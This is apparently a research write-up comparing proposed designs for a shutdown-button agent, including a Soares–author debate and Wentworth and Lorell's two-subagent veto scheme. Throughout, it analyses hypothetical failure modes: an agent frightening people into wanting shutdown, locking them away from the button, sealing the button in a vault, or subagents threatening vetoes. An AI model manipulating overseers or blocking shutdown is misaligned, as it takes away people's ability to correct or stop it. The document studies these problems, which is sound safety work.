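Nate Soares asked how the agent could respond to a wish for shutdown without having a reason to create or prevent it. In his example, bad luck on Monday lowers the value the agent expects from its normal work, so it might frighten people into wanting a shutdown. On Tuesday, its plans alarm people, and it might lock them away from the button. It could reason that their wish for shutdown has ordinary causes, but its goal refers to a wish set from outside.

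The author replied that training would never teach the agent this distinction. In the proposed simulations, something outside the model always sets whether people want to press. Frightening them doesn't change that, so the agent gets no reward for it. An agent that locks people out loses reward whenever the simulation makes them want to press. If people already want to press, setting the same wish from outside changes nothing.

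Soares wanted a description of the finished agent's beliefs that didn't rely on its training. As he understood it, the agent thinks a hidden coin has decided both whether people will want to press the button and which goal is right. The agent would want to know how the coin had landed, and it could find out by frightening people and seeing whether they tried to press the button. If they stayed calm, it would know that its normal goal applied.

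The author agreed that the agent would have a strong incentive to find out whether people wanted to press the button. To make it less informative for the agent to frighten people, the author proposed letting the wish to press begin at any time, so that people who were calm today might still want to press it tomorrow. Soares thought the agent would still gain by making people reveal their wishes sooner. The author answered that frightened people might hide their wishes, and that keeping the button within easy reach would reveal more. But the author allowed that some pressure might work, such as pretending that the button would soon be out of reach.

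#### The agent they could both describe

Soares eventually reduced the proposal to a single assumption. The agent is certain that its actions can't affect how people's desire to shut it down changes over time. If that desire ever passes a threshold, the shutdown goal is right, and otherwise the normal goal is. Soares accepted that such an agent would watch people very closely but would not manipulate them about the button. It would also have no button-related reason to hide that its aims conflicted with theirs. He considered it progress that he couldn't find a flaw within half a minute.

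The author agreed that this was the main insight for the stop button but objected to one way Soares had stated it. If an endless series of coin tosses determined what people wanted, someone would almost certainly want the button pressed eventually. The agent would therefore conclude from the start that the shutdown goal applied and would press the button itself.

They also disagreed about whether training could produce the agent. Soares expected a capable agent to notice that people's attitudes changed just after it did something alarming. It would then conclude that it controlled which goal applied, and would again have reasons to manipulate people. He compared this to people inventing condoms, although evolution never selected for that specifically. General skills can produce behaviour that training never directly rewarded. The author thought a neural network could learn an exception if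 every training example supported it, but admitted underestimating the problem.

Both saw that others could exploit the assumption through bets. In one example, someone offers the agent a $100,000 bet on whether it will be shut down if it does something very unsafe. The agent thinks shutdown is unlikely, so it accepts the bet for the money. Because it believes its behaviour can't make people want to stop it, it overlooks that the unsafe act will most likely get it shut down. This is worse than losing money on an ordinary bet, because the agent does the unsafe thing to try to win.

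Soares said that his colleagues had studied a close relative of the design. Their agent switches goals after a press without treating the press as evidence about which goal is right. The agent in *Stop button* does treat a press as evidence, which gives it a reason to keep the button, but it relies on a more fragile false belief. Soares thought the proposal contained a good idea, but it didn't make him expect a satisfying solution.

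### Two subagents with a veto

Wentworth and Lorell give each of the agent's two goals to a separate subagent:

- The first maximises E[Ua | do(no press), observations].
- The second maximises E[Ub | do(press), observations].

Both subagents must agree to an action, or the agent takes a default action instead. Each is certain that the button will end up in the state it plans for, so they readily agree that whichever turns out to be right will control the agent afterwards. Until then, each rejects any plan that is worse than the default by its own standard. For example, the second subagent would normally veto building a helper machine that pursued only Ua.

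This keeps options open without a forecast. If the agent in the coin game could wait until after the press to make its item, both subagents would agree to wait, and the agent would earn 2.5 on average, but in the actual game it has to choose beforehand. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* doesn't specify a bargaining rule, but suppose the subagents maximise the product of their gains over making nothing. If they make paperclips in a fraction m of games, the product is 3m × 2(1 − m), which is highest when m is one half.

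They could use the coin to divide the games equally, but neither would care which item went with heads. So the agent might follow the coin by luck, but it has no reason to.

#### A button locked in a vault

Wentworth and Lorell were least confident of their claim that the agent won't manipulate the button. One objection involved a lottery that gives the agent control of the button, but the objector accepted that this objection works only with ordinary conditioning. The objector then raised the concern that both subagents want to know the button's state accurately because they have bet everything on it. Someone could cut the wires or block the camera, so both subagents might prefer to keep the button in a guarded vault with no people nearby.

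Neither subagent would do this to prevent a press, since each thinks people have no effect on the button, but it would still keep people from reaching the button and pressing it. The proposal isn't designed to make the agent protect the button or its operators, so nothing in it discourages the vault. *Stop button* does better here, because its objective loses value if people can't press the button when they want to.

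#### False beliefs and vetoes

Changing an agent's utility function instead of its beliefs doesn't by itself prevent bad bets. One commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* preferred the approach of Soares and colleagues, who changed the utility function, arguing that an agent shouldn't lose capability by acting on false beliefs. But Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the two approaches can produce the same choices when the agent can't influence the event. For example, an agent with accurate beliefs whose reward is constant whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, just like an agent that is certain the coin won't land heads.

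The veto causes other problems. The obvious default after a veto is to do nothing, but a shutdown subagent content with that would block all work, so the designers have to give it something to gain from cooperating. It could also threaten to veto everything unless it got a larger share, and one commenter suggested that each subagent would have a reason to destroy the other before the button is pressed.

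The third subagent that Wentworth suggested, which profits from the others' mistaken bets, might also help the agent use the coin. But if that subagent had bet that the button would be pressed, it would profit from causing the press.

### How the designs compare

In the table, "unknown" means that none of the published discussions settles the question.

| Design | Heeds the coin? | Avoids influence? | Avoids bad bets? | Reflectively consistent? |
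|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential counterfactual | Yes | No, it manages the news | Not if the real odds differ from the fixed ones | No |
| Causal counterfactual with a random event | No | Leaves the button alone but may prevent other resistance | No | Yes, if the weights are fixed |
| Causal counterfactual with a mechanism that reads the coin | Yes | Only if the agent can't affect the coin | No | Yes, if the mechanism is fixed |
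| Corrected weights | Yes | No, it may replace people's decision with a coin toss | Yes, according to Armstrong | In the coin game; otherwise unknown |
| Stratified indifference | Yes | Partly, but it may stop its later self from obeying | Unknown | No |
| *Stop button* | No, but it heeds the wish to press | Disputed | No | Unknown; it may delegate to machines the button can't stop |
| Two subagents | No | Probably, but it may put the button out of reach | No | Unknown |
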